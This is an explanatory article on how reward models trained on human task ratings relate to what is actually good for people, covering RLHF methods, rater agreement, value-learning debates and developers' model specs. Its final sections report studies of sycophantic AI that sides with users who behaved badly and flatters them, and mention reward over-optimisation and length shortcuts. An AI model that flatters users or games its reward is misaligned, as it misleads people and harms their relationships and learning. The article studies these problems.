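# How well reward models trained on task ratings generalise to overall human preference

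## What is a reward model, and what is it trained on?

A reward model is a program that reads a request and an answer and returns a score, a numerical estimate of how good the answer is. Companies that build AI assistants train reward models on human judgements of sample answers, then use the scores to train the assistants. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to summarising text. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it has been a standard part of training the language models behind chat assistants.

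Early in this procedure, people compare a small number of answers to requests. The reward model then scores requests and answers that nobody has rated. Most of the human judgements are task ratings, which record how well an answer did what the request asked. People also want an assistant to be good for them overall, and whether a score fitted to task ratings can measure that too depends a good deal on how the training works.

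### From rankings to a trained assistant

Much later work follows the recipe of InstructGPT, an OpenAI system that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which did not reliably follow instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write good answers to requests, or "prompts", and then trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The resulting system responded in roughly the right manner.

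The researchers then sampled several answers from their models for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked four to nine of them from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these comparisons. It was a language model whose last layer had been replaced so that it output a single number instead of predicting the next word.

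In the last stage, the assistant being trained, called the policy, wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This stage used no human labels. The researchers penalised the policy for drifting from its starting point, to guard against over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

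The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Most of the prompts came from customers trying out early versions of the model in OpenAI's test interface. About 46% asked for a piece of writing such as a story, 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas and 8% were chat. Over 96% of the data was in English. The contractors who ranked the answers had usually not written the prompts, so they had to infer what the user wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they could get this wrong. The researchers also prioritised helpfulness in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care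 about".

Other developers ask raters to score a single answer, say from 1 to 5, or to choose between answers. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers mostly train on the choices. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer (an early one at Anthropic had eight grades), but developers usually discard the strength and keep only which answer was "chosen" and which was "rejected". A chosen answer may still be wrong, because the rater only preferred it to the alternative shown. Paid workers produce the data for the most popular models, and Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000.

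### How choices become scores

Raters supply choices, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. To get from one to the other, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

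$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The logistic function, written σ, turns any gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 1 point more than B, the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, which is about 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of 3 points gives about 95%.

Developers fit a reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each pair adds a loss of $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, and training reduces the total. Suppose the reward model scores answer A 1 point above answer B. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, and a wider gap would make the second loss larger. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the total loss over their choices is lowest at a gap of about 1. The size of the gap therefore reflects how consistently raters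 prefer one answer, which is not necessarily how much better that answer is.

Lambert notes that adding 5 points to every score would change none of these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set theirs by shifting the scores so that the answers written by contractors averaged zero. For Llama 2, Meta tried to put the strength of preference back into the formula by requiring a wider gap between scores where raters had marked a clearer difference. Meta dropped the idea for Llama 3 when the gains shrank.

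### How accurate reward models are

The usual measure of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. Random guessing scores 50%. InstructGPT's reward models reached 72.4% on the choices of the contractors whose data they were trained on, nearly matching the 72.6% rate at which those contractors agreed with one another.

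A reward model can't reliably predict choices that people themselves are split on, so disagreement between raters limits its accuracy. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats that figure as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels, and its own model was 65.7% accurate on held-out pairs.

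The true bound may well be higher. Suppose that on every pair 83 people in 100 favour the same answer. Two people picked at random then agree about 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²), but a reward model that always picks the majority's answer predicts a random person's choice 83% of the time. Now suppose instead that people are unanimous on 44% of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest. Agreement is again 72%, but no model can predict a random person's choice more than 72% of the time. OpenAI's contractors agreed at about this rate, so the true bound could be anywhere between about 72% and 83%, and OpenAI's reward models may have had room to improve.

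*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences among AI-generated graphic designs, has five votes on each pair, and on average 74.1% of the raters sided with the majority. A model that always picks the majority's choice can score somewhat higher than that. But three-to-two splits are close to coin tosses, and *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% on this data as suspect, probably a sign that test labels leaked into training or that the labels were faulty. Whether an accuracy of 75% is excellent or mediocre therefore depends on the dataset.

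The figure also depends on where the test pairs come from. Developers usually set aside some of the pairs they have collected and test on those held-out pairs. The reward model has never seen them, but they come from the same raters, the same kinds of prompt and the same rating question as the rest. A more demanding test changes one of these. A difference between the data a reward model learned from (the source) and the data it has to score later (the target) is called a distribution shift. The difference can be in the tasks, the raters, the systems that wrote the answers, or the question put to the raters.

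Ouyang and colleagues tested a mild shift in raters. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and accuracy fell from 72.4% to 69.6%. That drop is small, but the contractors all came from the same hiring pool and worked under the same instructions on the same sort of prompt.

Changing the task can matter much more. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with human choices, using only pairs that had a clear winner. Both models predicted coding choices less accurately than mathematics choices. A publicly available model scored 70.8% on mathematics and 57.3% on coding, and with only 195 coding pairs, the coding figure is barely distinguishable from guessing. A proprietary model scored 87.5% and 73.9% on the same pairs, so its coding predictions were still well above chance.

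Some shift is unavoidable, because training moves the policy's answers away from the ones that raters compared. According to Lambert, developers try to limit this by collecting comparisons on answers from the current family of models. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, warns that a reward model may track human preferences well in general but still diverge from them on inputs that were rare in its training data.

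### Scalar, generative and implicit reward models

InstructGPT's reward model outputs only a number. Researchers call this type scalar or discriminative. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) also lists generative and implicit reward models.

A generative reward model is a language model that is given a request, one or more answers and instructions for judging, and writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. *RRC* (2026) names scalar and generative models as the two mainstream types and proposes a way to turn the rankings of generative ones into rewards for training. Generative models have tended to score lower on reward model benchmarks, by Lambert's account, but at least one large developer has switched to them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, says that the company stopped using scalar reward models for tasks that are hard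 to check. Instead, the policy itself grades the answers using rubrics (written lists of criteria), and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answering. DeepSeek reports needing only a small set of human annotations for this, so more of the standard for judging answers must come from the rubrics and the model's own reasoning.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) does without a separate reward model. Its method trains the policy directly on chosen and rejected answers, and the reward survives only as a quantity one can compute from the policy:

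$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained policy writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the model before this training, and β is a constant. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more likely. Putting this $r$ into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for the policy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) points out that implicit and scalar reward models can share the same data, loss and starting language model, and differ only in how they compute the reward.

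Automatic checkers, which compare a final answer with a known solution or run code against tests, have replaced reward models in much of the training for mathematics and programming. Open-ended conversation has no known solution to check against, so it still needs a reward model. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small language model with each method. Scores on a mathematics test were nearly the same, at 79.8% after training with a checker on mathematics prompts and 79.2% after training with a reward model on chat prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the runs that used only a checker won at most 35% of comparisons, while the run with a reward model on chat prompts won 61%. Another language model decided those comparisons, so the gap is an estimate of what people would have preferred.

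### A narrow source for a general score

A reward model has to score many kinds of output across many tasks, and Gehrmann adds that the score must also reflect things beyond the quality of the text, such as whether the assistant was right to refuse a request. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes how developers train the model on the pooled choices of many crowdworkers and then use it to rate any text. Helpfulness, honesty, tone and length all affect this single score, as Lambert observes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, and so do the rater's culture and the design of the rating screen.

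Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and they did not equate these with broader human values. During training, however, the reward model's score steers the policy on every request, whoever might have made it. The reward model's labels come from a limited set of tasks and one way of asking people what they think, so it is unclear how far the score can serve as a general measure of what people want.

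## How does doing a task well differ from being good for a person?

Suppose a history student asks an AI assistant to write an essay on the causes of the First World War, due the next morning. The assistant can write it, or it can reply with an outline, some questions and an offer to comment on a draft. Suppose it writes the essay, and the essay is accurate, well argued and the right length. Whether the essay was a good answer depends on which of three judgements one is making.

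When a student asks for an essay, a task rating covers only that request, so a finished essay scores near the top and an outline scores badly because it isn't an essay.

To give an overall preference, a rater chooses on the spot which answer is better all things considered, using what they know at the time. The student would probably choose the essay. A student who fears the university's plagiarism checks might choose the outline, and so might a teacher who thinks students should write their own coursework. These raters can agree about how good the essay is and still choose differently, because they may take anything into account.

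Goodness for the person is how much the exchange benefits the student, including later effects that nobody can see yet. The same essay, with the same task rating, may help a student who already knows the material and badly needs sleep, while a student who needed the practice may later fail an exam.

Researchers often use "preference" for several of these things. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses "elicited preference" for anything that a training method collects from people, and distinguishes it from a welfare preference, which concerns only the person's own welfare, and an all-things-considered preference, which also includes moral and social considerations. In the paper's example, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their replies are decent evidence about their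 immediate welfare but poor evidence about whether the model should do it, since nobody asked the copyright holders. The student's classmates, like the copyright holders, are third parties whose interests matter. A teacher who chooses the outline out of fairness to them may be right, all things considered, but the choice is then weak evidence of what is good for the student.

### Good of its kind and good for someone

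The philosopher Peter Geach argued in 1956 that "good" works like "big" rather than "red". We can check separately that a red car is red and that it is a car, but a big flea is big only for a flea. Geach held that the standard for "good" likewise depends on the noun. A good essay is good as an essay, which doesn't imply that it is good in any other respect.

Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed the idea. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard. Anyone who knows what a toaster is knows roughly what a good one does, but there is no such standard for pebbles. Thomson also recognised other ways of being good, including being good for someone, and denied that there is a further property of being simply good. Something can be excellent of its kind and still be very bad for someone, as a poison is for whoever drinks it.

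Raters judge how good a response is as the kind of thing requested, such as an essay or a joke. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to the same prompt, so they never had to decide whether a good essay is better than a good joke. The reward model still scores essays and jokes on one scale. Raters can call one essay better than another without meaning that it benefits anyone more, so their rankings don't ensure that this scale measures benefit.

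### What the student's good consists in

Whether the essay benefits the student depends partly on what is good for a person. Philosophers commonly follow Derek Parfit (1984) in dividing theories of well-being into hedonist, desire-based and objective-list accounts.

A hedonist thinks a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. They would weigh the relief and free evening that the essay brings against any misery in the exam hall and any lost enjoyment of writing well. If the student passes anyway and never has to write another essay, a hedonist sees nothing wrong with what happened.

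On a desire-based account, people do well when they get what they want. The student wanted an essay and got one, but may also want to become a lawyer who can argue a case on paper, and the finished essay doesn't help with that. Parfit used the example of an addict to show that it matters which desires count. The addict has a free lifetime supply of a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. If we add up satisfied desires, the addict's life seems to go very well. Most people would rather not have that life, so many defenders of the desire account give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, or to what they would want if they knew the consequences. A student with those preferences might still ask for the essay.

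Objective-list theorists hold that some things, usually including knowledge, achievement and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. On this view, the student is worse off for missing a chance to gain some knowledge and a small achievement, even if the student never minds. But a free evening with friends also counts as good for the student, and these theorists seldom specify how much weight each good should get.

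On any of these accounts, whether the essay is good for the student depends on facts about the student that are not in the essay. A reward model that reads only the request $x$ and the answer $y$ must give the same score when two students send the same words and receive the same essay. If it were trained on the benefit to the person, $g$, it could at best learn the average, $E[g \mid x, y]$. If the essay leaves 70 of every 100 students who send this request better off by 1 unit and 30 worse off by 3 units, the average is (70 × 1 − 30 × 3)/100, or −0.2. Even with perfect data on how the essay affected every student, the reward model would score it as harmful, which is wrong for 70 of the 100. It could do better only if the request also contained information about who was asking.

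### Narrow and ambitious value learning

AI researchers have drawn a related distinction between narrow and ambitious aims for a system that learns what people want. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (2015), Paul Christiano, who later helped to develop RLHF, describes them as ends of a spectrum. A narrow learner learns the subgoals that a person is pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct what the person would recognise as mistakes, but it does not pursue wildly different short-term goals to serve the person's long-term values. An ambitious learner learns the person's preferences about very distant outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow.

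If a student asks for an essay to meet a deadline, a model that has learned only to do the task well would write it and perhaps correct a wrong date in the request. A model that has tried to learn what is good for the student might conclude that their education matters more than the deadline and withhold the essay.

Rohin Shah states the ambitious aim more formally in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018). The system uses human behaviour to learn a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every possible course of events. The function should capture "what humans care about", so that a system maximising it could make the world better for people than they could themselves. Shah sets practicality aside to define the behaviour we want, so the definition may assume unlimited computing power and data, even data from placing people in simulated worlds with false memories and watching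 what they do.

Neither writer thinks this is close to working. Christiano notes that people give inconsistent answers to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and doubts that there is always a unified "what I want" to find. Shah, in the discussion below the post, calls ambitious value learning difficult and "probably not what we should be aiming for". One reason is that a system can't do better than people unless it has a model of their mistakes. The student may have thought it through and decided that sleep matters more than this essay, or the request may be a lapse they will regret. The behaviour is the same either way, so the designers have to build in an assumption about which requests are mistakes. If that assumption is wrong, the system learns the wrong values. A commenter adds that people with different life experiences end up with different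 values, so even unlimited experiments might not reveal one consistent function.

Christiano grants that the narrow aim has an obvious weakness. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and helping with today's subgoals seems to leave most of that benefit unused. He responds that the subgoals cover more than they appear to. People want to stay in control of their AI systems, acquire resources and better understand what they want, and a narrow learner could apply all its ability to those aims. It could also help people deliberate with fewer errors, and their conclusions could then serve as a better definition of what they value. People with capable assistants may also be able to form and carry out sophisticated plans of their own. Christiano expected narrow learning to make advanced AI much easier to control, but admitted that nobody understood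 very well how the two were related.

Most research on learning from preferences has aimed narrowly to get the wanted behaviour within some domain, without expecting it to carry over to situations unlike those in the data. Domains range from one person's taste in food to everything that anyone might ask, and at the large end the narrow problem starts to look like the ambitious one. A general chat assistant works near that end, but its reward model was trained on labels that came from narrow judgements.

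### Role norms against preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this mismatch is a reason to stop treating preferences as the target. They accept a single score where people readily trade one value against another, as when they buy groceries, plan a trip or want a maths homework problem solved. With homework, people know roughly how much extra length they will accept for a more careful solution. But few have decided how to weigh a correct solution against the student learning to find one, and rating the solution does not require them to. Because raters make such limited judgements, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect reward models to guide behaviour reasonably well in the context of the ratings and to generalise poorly outside it. They infer this prediction from the kind of question raters answer, so it still needs experimental testing.

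Their alternative is to train a system to meet the norms of its role, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not presume to know what the person wants. When the person faces a hard choice, it helps them make an informed decision and does not pretend to know which option is best. It gives weight to the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and it respects other people enough to refuse to harm them. It might ask the student whether the essay is for a course, or write it and mention that an exam usually follows.

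In Geach's terms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues change the noun that "good" describes, so that raters judge whether this was a good assistant instead of a good essay. A good doctor is partly one who is good for patients, and a good assistant is plausibly similar with respect to users. Ratings of how good the assistant is could then carry information about how good it is for the user, provided that raters do judge the assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do this in part. In their view, annotators who judge answers by standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness are usually applying a norm, whatever developers call it, rather than reporting what they would want as users.

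Those who take preferences as the target have a good reply: correct the preferences. A system could aim at what the student would want with better information or after more thought. Christiano suggests a similar definition, in which something is valuable to the extent that one would judge it valuable after extensive deliberation. If the student would have chosen the outline had they known about the exam, the outline is the right answer, and we don't need a theory of roles to explain why. Defenders of preferences can also argue that norms come partly from preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate and agree on the norms, and much of what people would bring to that negotiation is their preferences about how assistants should behave.

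Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as part of a solution, but object that people's values can also change without anyone becoming better informed. After two years of receiving finished essays, the student might no longer care about writing well. The student would have objected to this change at the start but be content with it at the end, and need not have been wrong about any fact at either time. Better information doesn't settle which of the two preferences the assistant should have served, and a system that tries to satisfy whatever the student currently wants may end up changing what the student wants. Role norms don't obviously fill this gap in the preference view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want a good assistant to let values change in acceptable ways and to avoid manipulation, but somebody still has to decide which changes are acceptable.

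Both sides of the dispute can accept that a rater's choice is evidence about the goal rather than the goal itself, and for anyone building a reward model, this matters more than the dispute. The quality of that evidence depends heavily on what the developer asked the rater.

### What raters have been asked

Four well-known collections of ratings show how much the question put to raters varies. They are OpenAI's data for InstructGPT, Anthropic's 2022 helpful and harmless data, Nvidia's 2023 HelpSteer, and PRISM, a 2024 academic project in which 1,500 people born or living in 75 countries talked to 21 language models.

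| Data | Whose requests | What the rater judged |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Mostly other people's | Order of several answers, plus overall quality from 1 to 7 |
| Anthropic | The rater's own | Which of two answers is more helpful; in a separate set, which is more harmful |
| HelpSteer | Prepared prompts | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 4 |
| PRISM | The rater's own | Each answer, on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect" |

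HelpSteer's questions are the closest to pure task ratings. Correctness means including the relevant facts without errors, and verbosity means the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asked for. Even helpfulness is judged as a response to the prompt. The student's essay would do well on every quality, and a rater would have nowhere to record a worry about the student.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sum up OpenAI's question as how well the answers follow the instructions, but OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation were broader. They asked contractors to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer followed the user's intention and helped the user solve the task. Harm included psychological and social harm, so the instructions did cover effects on people, but only to rule out damage, not to reward benefit. In borderline cases, contractors were to ask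 which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them "with this task". That comes close to judging the assistant's role, but "with this task" limits the judgement to the essay.

Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The crowdworkers wrote their own messages, asking for advice or for help with a task, and judged the answers they received. A crowdworker who thought an outline helps a student more than an essay could choose the outline. This makes the choices harder to classify, because one person may have judged how well the answer did the task while another judged how it would likely affect them.

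PRISM's slider comes closest to measuring an overall preference. It doesn't name a quality to rate, and participants used it to rate answers in conversations they had started themselves. They rated qualities such as factuality and creativity separately, after the conversation. But crowdworkers and paid participants often talk to a model because the study requires it, with no deadline or exam depending on the answer. All four projects collected their ratings at the time, and none followed up to find out what came of an answer. The ratings therefore reflect whether an answer was good for the person only as far as raters guessed at this and chose to count it.

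### What developers say they are aiming for

Anthropic's published aims for Claude go beyond doing the task. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and they write that the document plays a crucial role in training. In a passage quoted in Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude's Constitution with sharper focus on ethics and safety*, they ask for attention to "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that people would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills, so by this standard it matters a good deal whether the student came to learn history or just to get through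 a compulsory course.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, whose first version, from 2024, handled a similar student through an instruction from the developer. *Introducing the Model Spec* explains that a developer who has set the model up as a maths tutor can forbid it to give a ninth-grader the full solution, and the model should then offer hints even if the student wants the answer. Doing the task well then means giving hints. The developer has narrowed the gap between the task and the student's good by writing that good into the task, but a student using a general assistant has no third party to do this.

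In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI described a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. OpenAI added that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company wrote that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values. Two of the five values in the new version apply directly to the student. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. A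 new part of the Spec covers how the model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to work out what someone intends. These could supply some of the information about the student that is missing from a bare request.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that deals most directly with ratings. OpenAI writes that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in cases they did not anticipate. It also warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. Instead, OpenAI says the model should raise what the user may have overlooked, such as the chance that they will regret sending an angry email, and then let the user decide. For the student, this probably means mentioning the exam and writing the essay if the student still wants it.

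It is less clear how a model should weigh these values in a hard case. Mowshowitz complains that several principles already settle many of the new examples, so the examples show little about cases where the principles conflict. The student's request is such a case, because being faithful to the student's intent favours the essay, while strengthening the student's abilities favours the outline.

Neither company could get what it describes just by collecting more ratings of the kind in the table. Raters would have to know what the user would endorse on reflection, and be asked about it. OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. According to Newsroom America, the company has been exploring new training methods to help models learn the five values and has promised to share results in future updates.

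## Do people rate highly the answers that are good for them?

Even a reward model that predicted every rating perfectly would reproduce the raters' mistakes. If people tend to prefer answers that do them no good, the model would score those answers highly too, and better training on the same ratings couldn't fix this. How far reward models can serve a person's overall good therefore depends first on how closely people's ratings reflect it.

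An ideal experiment would show people two answers to the same request, record which one they prefer, and find out months later which one left them better off. This is hard, partly because a person can usually act on only one of the answers, so researchers have done only parts of it. Some ask raters to predict the benefit, others measure how people fare without asking what they thought of the answers, and a few collect both ratings and some sign of benefit, but over a short period.

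### Asking raters to think ahead

The easiest remedy would be to change the question raters are asked. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) tested whether rankings change when raters think about the long run. They took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post they gathered the top-voted comment, another highly voted comment, and replies from the OpenAI models GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, coaching and human resources, and did not know who had written each reply.

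Each rater first ranked the four replies from best to worst overall. They then ranked them again by long-run benefit, imagining that the person followed the advice consistently over the next few months. In both rankings, raters placed the two AI models' replies above the two Reddit comments, and the gap was wider for long-run benefit. In this case, what raters liked agreed with what they expected to help.

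The two AI models did about equally well when raters chose the best reply overall. GPT-4o scored higher on long-term benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant (t = 1.78, p ≈ 0.08). Kumar and colleagues write in their discussion that raters preferred GPT-4o on long-term benefit, which is more than this test supports. Neither comparison tests whether changing the wording of the question changed the ranking.

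A second study, with 49 raters and 25 of the posts, found a clearer reversal. A language model edited the top Reddit comment and GPT-4o's reply, either on its own or following suggestions from the first study's raters. When raters chose the best reply overall, the Reddit comment edited without suggestions came first, and GPT-4o's reply edited without suggestions came second. When they judged long-run benefit, that Reddit comment fell to third, behind both versions of GPT-4o's reply. The Reddit comment edited with suggestions came last both times. The main text reports no significance test for the reversal, and the sample of raters was small.

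Length may have affected the ratings. Unaided editing nearly tripled the average length of the Reddit comments, from 113 words to 317, while the comments edited with suggestions stayed near 120 words. So the raters' favourite Reddit comment was much longer than their least favourite one.

Nobody followed up with the people who had written the posts, so the long-run rankings are the raters' predictions. The instruction also had raters imagine that the person kept following the advice, although they were supposed to consider motivation too, and much good advice fails because people stop following it. The same raters gave both rankings within minutes. Some may have changed their order because a second question seemed to call for a different answer, and others may have kept it to be consistent. The two studies suggest that the wording of the question can change how raters rank good answers when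 the choice is close, but they don't show which wording better identifies the answers that benefit people.

### What people say they value and what they reward

Another way to look for a gap is to compare stated preferences (what people say matters to them) with revealed preferences (what researchers infer from people's choices or ratings). *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) does this with 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 participants in PRISM, the collection of ratings from people born in 75 countries.

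Before talking to any model, participants rated how important seven qualities were to them on a scale from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 90 and factuality 89, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54. The survey did not mention length. Up to four models then answered each participant's opening message, and the participant rated every answer. Chen and colleagues compared the answers each participant received to the same message, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

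Of the twelve features measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer received about 5.6 more points on the 100-point slider. Relevance to the request, estimated by a program that compares meanings, was associated with 3.7 more points, and lists and headings with 1.9 more. Refusal phrases were associated with 2.1 fewer points. In later turns, where participants chose between two answers from the same model, the association with length was weaker, at 1.8 points.

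People may have favoured longer answers because they contained more of what they needed, since the median answer had only 57 words. Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative. Nobody checked whether they were, so the data can't show whether people rewarded information or were fooled by length, which is also a well-known shortcut for reward models.

Whether people rewarded the qualities they said they valued depended on how Chen and colleagues measured those qualities. They first measured them from the text, for example by counting numbers and capitalised words as a sign of factual content. On average, participants who considered a quality more important did not reward its textual sign noticeably more than others did. But these signs were crude, and the one for factual content was almost unrelated to how factual participants found an answer.

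The researchers then used other participants' opinions of the model that had written each answer. On this measure, people who cared more about a quality did give higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it. The effect disappeared when the researchers paired people's interest in one quality with the models' reputation for another. So people's stated priorities are meaningful, but they relate to impressions such as "informative" and reveal little about the concrete features behind those impressions.

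Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments on earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. Their general priorities among the seven qualities did not predict the weight they gave length.

These comparisons, all from late 2023, are between one kind of opinion and another, and none includes a measured outcome. They matter because a rater who sincerely wants factual answers can still rate longer answers more highly, and neither the rater nor the developer would learn this from the survey.

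### When people ask whether they were right

The most direct evidence of a conflict between ratings and benefit concerns sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with, flatter or validate its users excessively. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the term beyond agreeing with false statements. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the reply is sycophantic because it affirms the user's conduct, even though it contradicts what the user said.

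Eleven language models sided with the author, on average, in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged that the author behaved badly. Three experiments with 2,405 people in total then tested how such answers affect their readers.

In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 people discussed a real past dispute from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. About half talked to a version that sided with them, and the rest to a version that did not. On 7-point scales, the people whose chatbot sided with them rated its answers 0.46 points higher in quality than the others did, and were more willing to use it again. They were also 1.04 points more convinced that they had been in the right, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship by apologising, making things better or changing their own behaviour.

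In the other two experiments, 1,605 people read about a dispute, imagined themselves in it, and saw a single reply. The pattern was the same, and the drop in willingness to repair was larger, at 1.45 and 1.03 points. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after a reply that disapproved of their conduct, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

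The preference for the sycophantic version is modest, but a reward model can learn from it. Cheng and colleagues' confidence interval for the live chats implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a random person from the sycophantic group rated the answers higher than a random person from the other group about 59% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a score gap of about 0.36 in favour of siding with the user. This is only a rough guide to real training data, because each participant saw one version, and raters who see both side by side might notice the flattery or might like it even more.

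The participants seem not to have noticed that the chatbot was sycophantic. They often described it as "objective" or "fair". The researchers also told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI rated its quality about 0.64 points lower, but it affected their judgement of the dispute just as much, so the lower rating did not mean that the reply had done less harm.

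Cheng and colleagues compare ratings with intentions, not with what people later did. Someone who feels justified after a chat may still apologise the next day. The experiments also did not include a neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as support.

The live chats also lacked an independent judgement of who was at fault. In their preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) show that they instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Such a conversation would also make a user who had behaved well readier to apologise, which is hardly a benefit. The imagined disputes are better evidence here, since Reddit commenters had judged the person to be in the wrong. Even there, an apology partly benefits the other person rather than the user. But people usually have an interest in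 keeping their relationships, and an adviser who helps them see a real mistake serves that interest better than one who hides it.

Sycophancy has also caused problems outside experiments, most visibly when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The experiments show that ordinary users, not only unusually vulnerable ones, tend to prefer sycophantic answers.

### When doing the task removes the practice

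A field experiment in mathematics closely parallels the previous section's example of the history student who gets a finished essay and later fails an exam. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised problems after a lesson, then took an exam on the same material without help. During practice, some had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some had a version designed as a tutor, and the rest had only their usual books and notes.

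The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% compared with students who had only books, but its users scored 17% lower than that group on the exam. Judging by practice problems solved would therefore have ranked the chatbot above the books, the opposite of their order on the exam.

This experiment compares success at the task with a later outcome. The students did not rate individual answers, so it is not a direct test of ratings. It is still relevant because, in surveys, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not report learning less. They would therefore have had no reason to mark its answers down, even if asked about learning as well as the solution.

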